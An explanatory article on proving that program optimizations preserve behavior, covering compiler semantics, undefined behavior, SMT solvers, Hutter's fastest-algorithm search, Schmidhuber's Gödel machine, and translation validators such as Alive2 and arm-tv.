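# Equivalence-preserving program optimization and the limits of provable self-improvement

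## What does it mean to improve a program without changing what it does?

Program optimization means changing a program so that it runs faster or uses less memory while still doing the same job. Programmers do it by hand, compilers do it automatically as they translate source code into processor instructions, and lately AI agents do it too. In each case, somebody has to be confident that the changed program still does the same job. For many changes, a computer can check a mathematical proof that it does, but such a proof requires a mathematically exact definition of "the same job".

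### Behavior and equivalence

A program is a text, and proving anything about what it does requires a *semantics* for its language, a mathematical definition of what each program in that language does. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, relies on several, one for C and one for the assembly language of each processor it supports. Each semantics is a relation between programs and their possible behaviors. A program can have many behaviors because its input may vary and the language may leave some choices open.

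The *observable behavior* of a program is the part of its execution that an optimization must be proved to preserve. For CompCert, this means the program's input and output, its accesses to "volatile" variables (memory that hardware or other software may also access), and whether and how the program stops. CompCert deliberately excludes running time and memory use, because if running time counted, making a program faster would always change its behavior.

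Standard C calls this idea the "as-if" rule. A compiled program must behave as if the processor were executing the source line by line, but it need not work that way. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language* gives the example of a program that sets one ordinary variable to 0 and then another to 1. The compiler may reverse the order because nobody outside the program can tell.

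Two programs are *equivalent* if they have the same observable behavior on every input. *Program Equivalence*, a textbook chapter from the University of Pennsylvania, defines equivalence for a toy language. Two arithmetic expressions are equivalent if they give the same number whatever values the variables hold, as X − X and 0 do. The definition for commands also has to account for those that loop forever. Two commands are equivalent if, for any starting values of the variables, either both run forever or both stop with the same values in every variable.

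The chapter also proves that equivalence carries over from a part to the whole. A programmer who replaces 0 with X − X inside a large program knows that the new program is equivalent to the old one without proving anything about the unchanged lines. The work of proving a small change therefore depends on the size of the change, not the size of the program. Without this property, proofs about optimizations in real software would take an impractical amount of work.

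### Multiplying by 8 and dividing by 2

An eight-bit signed integer, whose leftmost bit counts as −128, can hold whole numbers from −128 to 127. A left shift by 3 moves every bit three places to the left and fills the gap with zeros. This multiplies the number by 8, just as writing three zeros after a decimal whole number multiplies it by 1,000. The number 5 is 00000101, which becomes 00101000, or 40. The number −1 is 11111111, which becomes 11111000, or −8. Shifting and multiplying give the same result even when the product is too big to fit. Eight-bit multiplication of 100 by 8 keeps only the remainder when 800 is divided by 256, which is 32, and shifting 01100100 also gives 32. The results match for all 256 inputs, so a compiler can use the shift wherever it is faster.

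Shifting an integer right by 1 and copying the sign bit into the gap is not equivalent to dividing it by 2.

| x | bits | x / 2 in C | x shifted right by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 00000111 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | 11111111 | 0 | −1 |
| −2 | 11111110 | −1 | −1 |
| −3 | 11111101 | −1 | −2 |

Division in C throws away the fraction, so −1/2 is 0. Shifting right by one bit rounds down, so −1 stays −1. The results differ only for odd negative numbers, which are 64 of the 256 possible values. A programmer who tried 0, 7, 100 and −2 would find nothing wrong. Adding 1 to negative numbers before shifting gives the right answer on every input, but takes an extra step or two.

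Tests for this optimization can be even weaker. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr describe how a unit test in LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler components, might only check that a shift instruction appears somewhere in the output, so the test would pass even if the shift were wrong.

### Why compilers aim at refinement

An improved program often doesn't need to be strictly equivalent to the original. It only needs to satisfy the *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, which may leave some choices open. For example, a specification for sorting people by surname can leave open which of two Smiths comes first, so a program that puts either one first satisfies it.

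C imposes no requirements on what happens in some cases, which are called *undefined behavior*. The standard example is signed overflow, where the sum of two signed integers is too large for the type. If x is a signed 32-bit integer, `x + 1 > x` is true for every x below the maximum, 2,147,483,647. At the maximum, a typical processor wraps around to −2,147,483,648, which makes the comparison false. But a C compiler may replace the whole expression with "true", as the LLVM Project's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011) explains. The optimized version and a literal translation that wraps give different answers for one input in about 4.3 billion, so they are not equivalent, even though both are correct translations of the C source.

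Compilers therefore aim for *refinement*, which means that every behavior of the new program is one that the old program or the specification allowed. Unlike equivalence, refinement can hold in one direction only. Lopes and Regehr illustrate this with two functions in LLVM's internal language, where division by zero is undefined. The first function divides x by y. The second returns 8888 if y is zero and otherwise divides x by y. A compiler may replace the first with the second, because the language allows any result when y is zero. It may not replace the second with the first, because a caller might rely on getting 8888. *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM* (Regehr, 2017) gives the general rule that an optimizer may make code more defined but never less.

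Real compilers have broken that rule. Course notes from the University of Washington reproduce a short C program that should stop immediately, but GCC, a major C compiler, once turned it into an infinite loop. The program contained the calculation 2147483647 − b inside an inner loop that never ran. GCC's optimizer moved the calculation outside that loop, where it did run, and the subtraction overflowed when b was negative. This introduced undefined behavior into a program that had none, and a later step exploited it.

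The usual reason a language tolerates such cases is speed. In a loop that counts from 0 up to and including N, a compiler that can ignore overflow can assume that the loop runs exactly N + 1 times. If overflow wrapped around, the loop would never end when N is the largest integer, and the compiler would have to allow for that and give up several useful optimizations. The drawback is that some programmers write `x + 1 > x` to check for overflow, and the compiler may delete the check. In GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, the option `-fwrapv` makes signed overflow wrap, and the rewrite to "true" is then wrong. Whether a change is correct therefore depends on the semantics as well as on the two program texts.

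The multiplication example has the same problem. In C the product −1 × 8 is −8, but a left shift of −1 is undefined, so a programmer who replaced the multiplication with a shift in the source would break the rule about definedness. A compiler can make the substitution safely at a lower level, where the shift has a definite result. *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026) lists both signed overflow and signed left shifts among the cases still undefined in the draft of the next edition of C as of August 2026.

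### What a machine can prove

Two kinds of software do most of the proving. An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") searches for values that satisfy a logical formula over integers, bit strings and similar data, or shows that there are none. To prove a claim, a user asks the solver for a counterexample, and the claim holds if none exists. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) teaches the method with the syllogism about Socrates. The user asserts that all humans are mortal, that Socrates is human and that Socrates is not mortal, and the solver reports that nothing satisfies all three. For the shifts, the user would ask for an x such that x × 8 differs from x shifted left by 3. The solver returns "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, which proves that the two are equal for every value of x. For division by 2 and the right shift, it returns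 "sat" and a counterexample such as −1.

Nobody has to think of the proof, but the search can take too long. Lopes and Regehr name floating-point arithmetic, division of wide integers and complicated memory operations as frequent causes.

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), checks every step of a formal proof. A person or another program has to find the steps, usually with the assistant's help, but the proof can use the full range of mathematical argument. This includes induction, which can prove facts about a loop that may run any number of times or a list of any length. Rocq automatically checks the proof for the CompCert compiler. According to the compiler's manual, that proof would fill hundreds of pages on paper, and no mathematician would be willing to check it.

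Neither kind of tool can settle every case, and no future tool will. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 dissertation, covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends on what a program computes and not on how its text is written. Equivalence to a given program is one such property. By the theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

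Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program is equivalent to one that squares its input. For any program A and any input to A, we could write a new program that first runs A on that input, ignores the result, and then squares its own input. This new program is a squaring program if A stops, and runs forever if A does. We could therefore use the procedure to determine whether A stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

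Proofs about particular programs are still possible, because the theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about all programs. The eight-bit shifts above, for example, can be checked by trying all 256 inputs. A checker can also be allowed to give up, provided that it never approves a wrong change. Or it can require whoever proposes a change to supply the proof, since checking a finished proof is mechanical even when finding it took ingenuity. Under both policies, some good improvements are not approved because no one found a proof in time. An Alignment Forum article, *Rice's Theorem*, adds that the theorem covers a program's ultimate answers and not the steps that lead to them. For example, anyone can find out whether a program stops within five steps on a given input by running it for five steps.

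A *proof gate* is a rule that accepts a change to a program only if the change comes with a checked proof. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself, has such a gate for its own changes. Acceptance by testing requires the new program to give the right results on the inputs somebody chose to try, whereas a proof gate for equivalence requires a proof that covers every input.

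### Behavior and cost

Anyone who says that a program has improved without changing what it does is making two claims, one about behavior and one about cost. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, write the task in a form that keeps them apart:

minimize t(f′) subject to a proof that f = f′

Here f is the existing function, f′ is its proposed replacement, and t(f′) is the time f′ takes on a fixed workload (a chosen collection of inputs). The existing function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a new one.

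An optimization must preserve the program's behavior on all inputs, and a proof can establish this once and for all, relative to the semantics of the language. The claim that it improves performance concerns a particular workload on a particular machine, and someone normally has to measure it. An equivalence proof does not show which program performs better, because equivalence is symmetric. The proof that a shift by 3 can replace a multiplication by 8 also allows the multiplication to replace the shift. A check that required only equivalence would therefore accept a program ten times slower than the old one.

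## Why is a speed-up the easiest self-improvement to prove?

A proof can cover speed as well as behavior if it bounds the new program's running time. Two theoretical designs from IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, make changes based on such proofs. Marcus Hutter's algorithm searches for faster equivalents of a given program, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine searches for useful changes to its own code.

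### Hutter's search for the fastest provable program

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts with a program p\*, which may be very slow, and an input x. His algorithm, called M, has to work out p\*(x). It runs three processes at once:

- Process A gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system, shortest first. Some of them prove that a program p gives the same result as p\* on every input and never runs longer than a stated bound t<sub>p</sub>. A puts each such program on a list, along with its bound.
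- Process B gets another 10%. It calculates what the bounds on the list come to for this particular x, and keeps track of the lowest.
- Process C gets the remaining 80% and runs the program with the lowest bound so far. It allows 1 step, then 2, then 4, then 8, starting afresh each time with whichever program is then the best, until one of them finishes.

The answer is correct whichever program finishes, because C only runs p\* itself or programs with a proof of equivalence to it. Hutter shows that for every program p that has such a proof,

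time<sub>M</sub>(x) ≤ 5 · t<sub>p</sub>(x) + d<sub>p</sub> · time<sub>t<sub>p</sub></sub>(x) + c<sub>p</sub>

The left side is M's running time on x. The first term on the right is five times the proved bound for p. The allowance that finally suffices may be twice what p needs, and the earlier, failed attempts together can take as long again, for a total of four times what p needs. C has only 80% of the machine, so the factor is 4 divided by 0.8, which is 5.

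The second term is the time needed to calculate the bound, multiplied by d<sub>p</sub>. This calculation is usually quick. The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices has the bound 2n³, and calculating 2n³ takes far less time than multiplying the matrices. The multiplier d<sub>p</sub> is large, since it doubles with every bit added to the program or its bound, but it doesn't depend on x. The last term, c<sub>p</sub>, is the time needed to find the proof, and it doesn't depend on x either.

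Suppose M receives the standard program for multiplying matrices. A faster method, due to Volker Strassen, takes time proportional to about n<sup>2.81</sup>. For large enough matrices, M's running time comes within a factor of about five of Strassen's, even though M is not given his method. If a provable method took time proportional to n² log n, M would come equally close to that one. Hutter did not know whether such a method existed.

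The constant c<sub>p</sub> makes A impractical, because A may have to check nearly all of the almost 2<sup>l+1</sup> possible proofs of at most l bits before it reaches the right one. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, that means more than 10<sup>301</sup> candidates. A computer that had checked a billion billion candidates every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10<sup>36</sup>. The constant matters less as inputs grow, but nobody will ever supply an input large enough for that to help.

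Hutter admits that his constants are "tremendous" and suggests two remedies. If M has to run the same program many times, A can continue from where it stopped, so the search happens only once. A better theorem prover could also replace the blind enumeration of proofs. He says the theorem is of no use at all for poorly specified problems, and neither remedy would change that.

### Functions that have no fastest program

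Hutter's result seems to contradict Manuel Blum's 1967 proof that some computable functions have no fastest program, even approximately. In *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem*, Weisstein gives a version in which any program that answers a certain yes-or-no question in time T can be replaced by one that takes time proportional to the logarithm of T. If the first program needs 2<sup>1,000</sup> steps, the second needs about 1,000. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on without end. Each improvement may fail on a finite number of inputs.

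The faster programs exist, but no general method can produce them. Van Emde Boas (1975) explains why in *Ten Years of Speedup*. Blum's proof defines a function f by going through a list of all programs. If a program on the list answers too quickly on some input, the proof gives f a different value there, so that program does not compute f. Each program is ruled out at most once. A program that computes f has to check for these cases, and the checks on programs early in the list take the longest.

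A faster program for f leaves out the checks on, for example, the first 100 programs and looks up the affected values in a stored table. The table must cover every input on which f was made to differ from one of those 100. A finite table is enough, but nobody can work out how long it must be, because some of the 100 never answer too quickly and there is no way to tell in advance which ones. Van Emde Boas describes a variant that stores only how many of the 100 will ever be ruled out. This gives 101 candidate programs, and at least one is correct, but there is no general way to find out which.

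Hutter's M avoids the problem by considering only programs that have a proof. A computer can list these programs by enumerating proofs, and M stays within a constant factor of every program on the list. But M also computes f, so by Blum's theorem some other program must beat M by much more than a constant factor. That program is correct and faster, but it cannot be on the list, so the formal system contains no proof that it is both.

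The loss is probably small in practice. Blum constructed his functions for the purpose, and van Emde Boas mentions the common objection that a program that is faster only on inputs beyond 10<sup>1,000</sup> is worthless.

Van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the formal system M uses cannot prove that M is equivalent to p\*. Such a proof would also show that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A related difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, arises when a self-modifying program has to rely on its successor's proofs.

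### The Gödel machine

M's proof search is fixed, so M can never speed up its own search. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) removes this restriction. A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The *solver* deals with the outside world, for instance by steering a robot, and receives rewards. The *proof searcher* looks for a rewrite of any part of the machine's software, including the searcher itself, and a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

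"Worth making" refers to a *utility function*, a formula that scores the machine's prospects. Schmidhuber's standard example is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The designers supply the axioms that the searcher needs to prove anything about this. Some describe the hardware, stating how each instruction changes memory. Others give the machine's initial state, including its own code, the rewards attached to various inputs, the resources each instruction uses, and the utility function. Environment axioms state what the designers know about how the world responds to the machine's outputs, which may be very little. The rest are ordinary axioms of arithmetic, probability and bit-string manipulation.

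The machine rewrites itself only after proving a *target theorem*, which has the form

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

where u is the utility function. A machine that doesn't switch carries on searching, and might find a better rewrite later. The right side includes the value of that possibility. A proof of the theorem therefore shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", on the assumption that the axioms are consistent. He also offers a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, which lets through any rewrite that provably does not make things worse.

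The proof searcher only has to show that making a change is worth more than not making it, without calculating either value. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. Making this change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without knowing how much it gains.

He also answers an objection based on Rice's theorem, which seems to imply that only trivial improvements are provable. He replies that "trivial" has a technical meaning in the theorem, and that scientists regularly prove results that are trivial in that sense but still interesting. He adds that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. This second point helps only so much, because even a subroutine that takes two 64-bit numbers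 has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, far too many to try. The machine would still need a general proof, which Rice's theorem does not rule out for a particular subroutine.

### Why equal behavior cancels

Schmidhuber does not explain why the subroutine example is so easy, but most of an explanation follows from his definition of utility. Suppose a machine can replace part of its solver with a faster, equivalent version. Assume for now that the environment responds to what the machine outputs, not to when it outputs it.

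1. Whether or not the machine switches, its first output is the same, because the two versions are equivalent.
2. The environment receives the same output in both cases, so it responds in the same way. If its responses are random, they have the same probabilities.
3. The machine then receives the same input in both cases and produces the same second output. By induction, the whole sequence of inputs and outputs is the same, or has the same probabilities.
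4. The rewards for those events are therefore equal too. In the comparison between switching and not switching, they cancel.

What remains is

u(switch) − u(do not switch) = value of the time saved − cost of switching

The argument works for every environment that responds only to outputs, so the machine does not have to identify its environment or calculate the expected rewards, however complicated they are.

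In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine that controls a robot finds at 8 p.m. that its fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8.30. To prove that it should change its plans and go shopping now, the machine needs axioms about shops, travel and hunger. It could prove that a faster subroutine is worthwhile without any of those axioms.

Some changes in behavior are also easy to justify. Schmidhuber imagines a world in which the best policy is to press a lever over and over, and a machine whose axioms include this fact. A short proof then shows that the machine should abandon its lengthy preparations and start pressing. The proof is easy because the designers have already given the machine a very simple description of its world. Without such a description, a speed-up is easier to prove than a change in behavior.

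### Where the cancellation fails

Switching to a faster subroutine must save more time than it takes. Suppose that each instruction lowers utility by one unit, the old subroutine takes 1,000 instructions per call, the new one takes 500, and the switch takes 20,000. The new subroutine saves 20,000 instructions over 40 calls, so to prove that the switch is worthwhile, the machine must prove that it will call the subroutine more than 40 times.

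The number of calls can depend on the environment. If the subroutine runs only when a customer places an order, the machine needs to know something about customers. Schmidhuber's example, a subroutine of the proof searcher, is especially favorable because it runs all the time, whatever happens outside. The machine can therefore work out the number of calls from its own code and a lower bound on its remaining life. However, a faster searcher also finds later rewrites sooner, which changes when the machine's behavior changes, so besides equivalence the proof has to show that this change in timing does no harm.

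The saved time must also have value. If running instructions carries no penalty and the machine would spend the extra time idle, a speed-up brings no gain. It then does not satisfy the strict target theorem, and if switching carries any penalty, it does not satisfy the relaxed one either.

The assumption about timing is the weakest part of the argument. In Schmidhuber's model the environment can change at every step of the machine's clock, so an output that arrives early may get a different response. For example, a robot arm drops parts onto a moving belt. A faster control program sends the same commands in the same order, but if it sends "release" half a second early, the part lands on the floor. The two programs are equivalent under a definition like CompCert's, which leaves out running time, but only the slower one earns the reward.

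One solution is to delay each output until the old program would have sent it, and to read inputs at the old times. The machine's interaction with the environment is then unchanged, so the cancellation holds again. The machine can still spend the saved time on proof search, but it no longer benefits from answering sooner.

Another solution is to prove that sooner is never worse. Sometimes this follows from the utility function alone. In one of Schmidhuber's sample tasks, the machine must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). The reward is 1/t, where t is the time taken, so halving the time doubles the reward. For the robot arm, the machine would also need axioms about the belt.

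### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, set out with him to build a working Gödel machine. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), they found the original design hard to program. Its utility function added up rewards over future clock steps, which was awkward to implement, and the design left unclear how the machine should store its knowledge of the environment and of its own lifetime.

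Their revised version represents the future as a *continuation*, an explicit description of the instructions the machine has yet to execute. The target theorem compares the continuation in which the machine waits until time t and runs the rewrite with the one in which it goes on as usual. As an example of a rewrite, they suggest a program that applies the optimizations of modern compilers.

They also argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is "always harmless", because although the searcher might take 50% of the processing time, a computer twice as fast makes up for it. But the owner has to buy the faster computer, and gets nothing for the money if the searcher never finds a proof.

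By 2011 they had built a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which a program can examine and change itself, but they had not built a full Gödel machine. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an October 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Sleight, the system Steunebrink had by then. Sleight gave running code access to its source, its variables and its list of unfinished function calls. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to stop and inspect itself.

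Steunebrink considered that part of the problem solved, but the proving was still unsolved. Theorem provers normally assume that what they reason about does not change, whereas a Gödel machine has to reason about running code, including the prover itself. He was still working on how to encode Sleight's semantics in a program that Sleight itself would run. Without that encoding, the machine cannot prove even that a subroutine has become twice as fast, because the proof has to start from what each instruction does.

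## How can a checker show that two programs behave alike?

Steunebrink's machine had no semantics that its own prover could use. Compiler developers are better placed, because the languages that compilers read and write have semantics that are usable by a solver, or nearly usable. Compilers also make many small changes that need checking, since they rewrite a program dozens of times while translating it into machine code.

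*Translation validation* means checking each output of an optimizer against its input, instead of proving the optimizer correct once for all inputs. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman presented the idea in *Translation Validation* in 1998. They pointed out that even a small revision to a compiler means redoing any proof about it, which discourages improvements. A validator compares only the input and output programs, so developers can change the compiler's internals freely. In their design, an analyzer searches for a proof that the two programs match, or for a run on which they differ. A separate checker, simple enough for a person to inspect, then checks the proof.

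### Code without loops

A program without loops takes a limited number of steps, so a checker can turn it into one formula by going through the instructions in order and replacing each intermediate variable with the expression that defines it. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) gives an example with two pieces of code that look quite different. One stores 5 in a variable and calculates 5 + i twice, while the other calculates it once and uses different variable names and a different order. After substitution, both return (5 + i) + (i × 5).

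The formula contains an "if … then … else" wherever the program branches, and if the program writes to memory, the formula also describes the memory afterwards. Gordin, Leviathan and Pnueli used this approach for loop-free C programs and their machine code in *Validating the Translation of an Industrial Optimizing Compiler* (2004). They represented each program as a single function from the state before it runs to the state after, and their validator compared the two functions.

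If the formulas still look different, a solver has to compare them. Suppose that x is a four-bit number and the original program calculates

s = (x OR 0100) AND 1010

OR gives a 1 wherever either number has a 1, and AND gives a 1 only where both do. Here the OR sets the third bit from the right and the AND clears it again, so an optimizer can leave out the OR:

t = x AND 1010

The checker uses the solver to search for an x that makes s and t differ. If the bits of x are x₃x₂x₁x₀, then s is x₃0x₁0, and so is t. No choice of bits makes them differ, so the solver returns "unsat", and the rewrite is correct for all 16 inputs.

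Now suppose the optimizer drops the constant 1010 by mistake and uses x in its place:

u = x AND (x OR 0100)

This always gives x, because every 1 in x is also in (x OR 0100). The result differs from s whenever x₂ or x₀ is 1. The solver returns "sat" with a counterexample such as x = 0001, for which s is 0000 and u is 0001.

This is a scaled-down version of a real bug in LLVM. One mode of its code generator for 64-bit ARM processors made the same mistake with 32-bit numbers, so a function returned 1 for the input 1 when it should have returned 0. Berger, Briles and colleagues found the bug with a validator called arm-tv (*Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend*, 2025). The formula for a rewrite like this one has only one line per bit, so a solver can handle wide numbers too. Superoptimizers use a solver to run the same check on each candidate program they find.

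### Loops

Substitution fails if a loop can run any number of times, because the formula would never end. A checker can use induction instead. This pair of loops is a simplified version of one in Necula's paper, with the original on the left:

```
i = 0                      r = 0
                           v = 3
while i < n:               while r < n:
    a[i] = g * i + 3           a[r] = v
    i = i + 1                  r = r + 1
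                               v = v + g
```

Both programs fill an array with 3, g + 3, 2g + 3 and so on. The optimized version replaces the multiplication on each pass with an addition, which is usually faster.

A *simulation relation* is a relation between the states of two programs that is kept as both run. For these loops, it holds each time both programs reach the "while" line, and it consists of three facts: i = r, g × i + 3 = v, and the two programs have the same contents in memory. Facts that stay true on every pass of a loop are called *invariants*. The proof has three parts, none of which involves a loop:

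1. At the start, i and r are both 0, and g × 0 + 3 is 3, which is the value of v.
2. Suppose the three facts hold at the start of a pass. The tests i < n and r < n then give the same answer, so the programs either both continue or both stop. If they continue, they write the same value to the same place. Afterwards i + 1 = r + 1, and g × (i + 1) + 3 = (g × i + 3) + g = v + g, so the facts hold again.
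3. When both programs stop, their memory is the same.

The programs therefore agree for every n. The second part assumes that writing to the array never changes g. If g were stored inside the array, the proof would fail. Necula's validator makes the same assumption as GCC, that two separate global variables never overlap.

Checking a simulation relation is routine once somebody or something has found it. A compiler could supply one with each optimization, but Necula didn't want to modify GCC, so his validator inferred the relation from the code before and after each stage of compilation. It matched the branches by rules of thumb and then solved for the equations between variables. It could check most of GCC's optimizations on single functions while GCC compiled the Linux kernel or GCC itself, and it made compilation four times slower. False alarms were rare for most optimizations, but for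 a few the validator raised one in about 10% of functions.

*Equivalence Checking as the Backbone of Compiler Development* (Bansal, 2022) describes how to find the equations by learning from wrong guesses. When the solver rejects a guess, it returns values of the variables for which the guess fails. If these values and the ones that follow from them are (i, r) = (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4), the checker tries r = 2i next. The checker also uses the values to decide which part of one program to pair with which part of the other. Trying every possible pairing would have taken millions of years in one of Bansal's examples, where the compiler had split a loop in two and made the second half process several elements at once.

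Two correctly paired loops can still store different values. In another of Bansal's examples, one loop stores b[i] / 2 and the other stores b[r] shifted right by 1. The relation i = r holds on every pass, but the check of a single pass fails if the array can contain −1, for the reason given in the first section.

The same methods can check a programmer's edits. *Regression verification* uses the old version of a program as the specification for the new one. The name comes from regression testing, in which programmers rerun old tests after a change.

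### Unrolling to a bound

A less demanding method, *bounded checking*, needs no invariants. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, so the resulting code has no loops, and it ignores any run that would need more passes. It finds every difference that appears within the bound but misses any that appears only in longer runs.

Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation*, illustrate the danger with an edit to a pair of nested loops. The inner loop adds b[i] × c[i] to a[i] for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the outer loop repeats the inner loop. The edit puts "if i < 2" in front of the addition, so the new version skips the addition from the third pass of the inner loop onward. A checker that unrolls each loop only once or twice finds no difference.

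Higher bounds quickly increase the amount of code to check. Two nested loops with a bound of 3 produce 9 copies of the inner body, and three nested loops with a bound of 15 produce 3,375. Jelvani and colleagues therefore give each loop its own bound. Three passes of the inner loop and one of the outer are enough to expose the faulty edit, with only 3 copies of the inner body.

The tool tries random combinations of loop bounds. If a check succeeds, the tool can skip all combinations with lower bounds, because that check already covers them. If a check runs out of time, it skips all combinations with higher bounds. For one function with three nested loops, the highest bound that worked when all three loops shared it was 10. With separate bounds, the tool could check 15, 15 and 6 passes, or 15, 2 and 15.

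Separate bounds extended the tool's checks on 22 of the 119 functions in a standard compiler test suite, 5 of 56 from the SQLite database and 4 of 86 from an audio encoder. They made no difference for two compression programs, mainly because the checks timed out regardless of the bounds. Even where the method helps, a check with a bound of 15 still misses a bug that first appears on the 16th pass.

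### Alive2

Jelvani and colleagues built their tool by modifying Alive2, a bounded validator for LLVM. Compiler developers use Alive2 widely, and Berger and colleagues counted more than 900 entries in LLVM's issue tracker that link to its online version. Researchers have also used Alive2 to train language models that optimize code.

Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, explain how it works. Alive2 takes a function in LLVM's internal language before and after an optimization, and checks for refinement. In simplified form, the condition is:

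for every input I and result O, if new(I) can be O, then old(I) can be O or something less defined

Alive2 uses the solver to search for a violation, meaning an input for which the new function can give a result that the old function could not have matched. The check must allow for more than one possible result because LLVM's language leaves some results open and represents them with two special values, *undef* and *poison*.

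A program gets undef when, for example, it reads memory it has never written to. Undef stands for any value of its type, and may be a different value each time the program uses it. If a is undef, 2 × a is always even, but a + a can be odd, because the two uses of a need not match. An optimizer may therefore replace a + a with 2 × a, but not 2 × a with a + a.

Poison is the result of certain faulty operations, such as a signed addition that overflows even though the code marks it as never overflowing. It spreads through arithmetic, so poison + 1 is also poison. Branching on poison is undefined behavior, but calculating it is harmless if nothing depends on it, so a compiler can move a calculation that might produce poison out of a loop. The move that led to GCC's infinite loop in the first section would have been legal in LLVM, because the unused result would only have been poison.

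Poison also makes some familiar algebra invalid. LLVM once optimized a sum of four eight-bit numbers, a + b + c + d, by calculating (a + c) + (b + d) with vector instructions, which do several additions at once. If the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and 0, the original reaches 100 without overflowing. The new version starts with 100 + 100, which exceeds the maximum of 127, so the result is poison. LLVM's developers fixed the bug by removing the promise that the new additions would not overflow.

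Memory is harder to encode, because a write through one pointer might change the value another pointer refers to. In *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues represent a pointer as a memory block's number and a position within that block. Each block has its own array in the formula, so a write to one block doesn't change the others.

In the main example, a function allocates a new block, stores 42 in it, and calls an unknown function g. It then writes 37 through the pointer that g returns, and returns the contents of the new block. LLVM removes the allocation and returns 42. This is correct only if g's pointer cannot lead to the new block. LLVM's rules guarantee this because g never received the block's address. In the encoding, the new block's number starts with a 1, and the numbers of blocks from outside the function start with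 a 0, so enforcing this guarantee adds almost no work for the solver.

Memory allocation is also difficult to model because it can fail when memory runs out, and only some C programs check for this. If the semantics assumed that allocation always succeeds, a compiler could delete the checks. If allocation could fail at any time, a program without checks would have undefined behavior, and the compiler could replace it with any code. Alive2 accepts an optimization only if it is correct under both assumptions.

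Lopes and colleagues aimed for Alive2 to raise no false alarms, since too many would have made it impractical. Alive2 usually treats an instruction it does not fully support as an unknown function that might return any value and change any memory. If the solver finds a counterexample that depends on what this function did, Alive2 reports that it could not decide.

Alive2 misses some bugs. Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 known LLVM bugs chosen at random, and it caught 29. It missed five because it assumed that function calls never change a local variable, even when the function has that variable's address. Another involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 does not support, and the last would have required unrolling a loop about 65,000 times.

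This balance suits a tool that looks for bugs, but not a proof gate. A gate that relied on Alive2 with a bound of 2 would have accepted the edit with "if i < 2".

Alive2 has worked well as a bug finder. Lopes and colleagues ran it on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own unit tests, which LLVM normally passes. It reported 121 violations of refinement, 15 of them due to faults in Alive2 or to tests that were bound to fail under it. The largest group, 43, came from optimizations that are wrong when a value is undef. The team reported 47 new bugs, and they and LLVM's developers had fixed 28 by the time the paper appeared. The work also led to eight patches to LLVM's language reference, because the optimizer was sometimes following one reading of an unclear rule.

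### From LLVM to machine code

Alive2 alone does not cover the last stage of compilation, in which a backend turns code in LLVM's internal language into processor instructions. LLVM's backends contain about a million lines of C++ and perform many optimizations of their own. Arm-tv checks the backend for 64-bit ARM processors by translating the ARM instructions back into LLVM's language and using an extended version of Alive2 to compare the result with the original function.

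To do this, arm-tv needs a semantics for each ARM instruction. Berger and colleagues wrote one by hand for about 1,400 instructions and derived another mechanically from a machine-readable description that ARM publishes. Testing found many bugs in the handwritten version and very few in the derived one.

Between 2022 and 2025, they found 45 new bugs that made LLVM produce wrong code, and LLVM's developers have fixed 39 of them. One bug affected code that replaces a single byte in a 16-byte vector. If the position was 16 or higher, LLVM's rules made the new vector poison, but the ARM code wrote the byte to memory outside the vector. An attacker who controlled the position might have been able to exploit this. The corrected code uses only the last four bits of the position, so the write always lands inside the vector.

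Most of the 45 bugs turned up in programs the team had generated or altered at random. Arm-tv found none in the code for SPEC CPU 2017, a benchmark made up of real programs, although it could not check all of that code.

### What makes the problem tractable

Small functions are much easier to check than large ones. With a ten-minute limit, Arm-tv ran out of time on 3.1% of the functions from LLVM's unit tests and 40% of those from SPEC, which tend to be larger and use more pointers. When Lopes and colleagues used Alive2 to check the compilation of SQLite, about 12,200 of the steps changed the code. Alive2 proved 2,314 of them correct and found violations in 38. Nearly all the others used unsupported features or exceeded its time or memory limits. Giving the solver five minutes instead of one increased the number of proofs by less than 5% across the five programs they tested.

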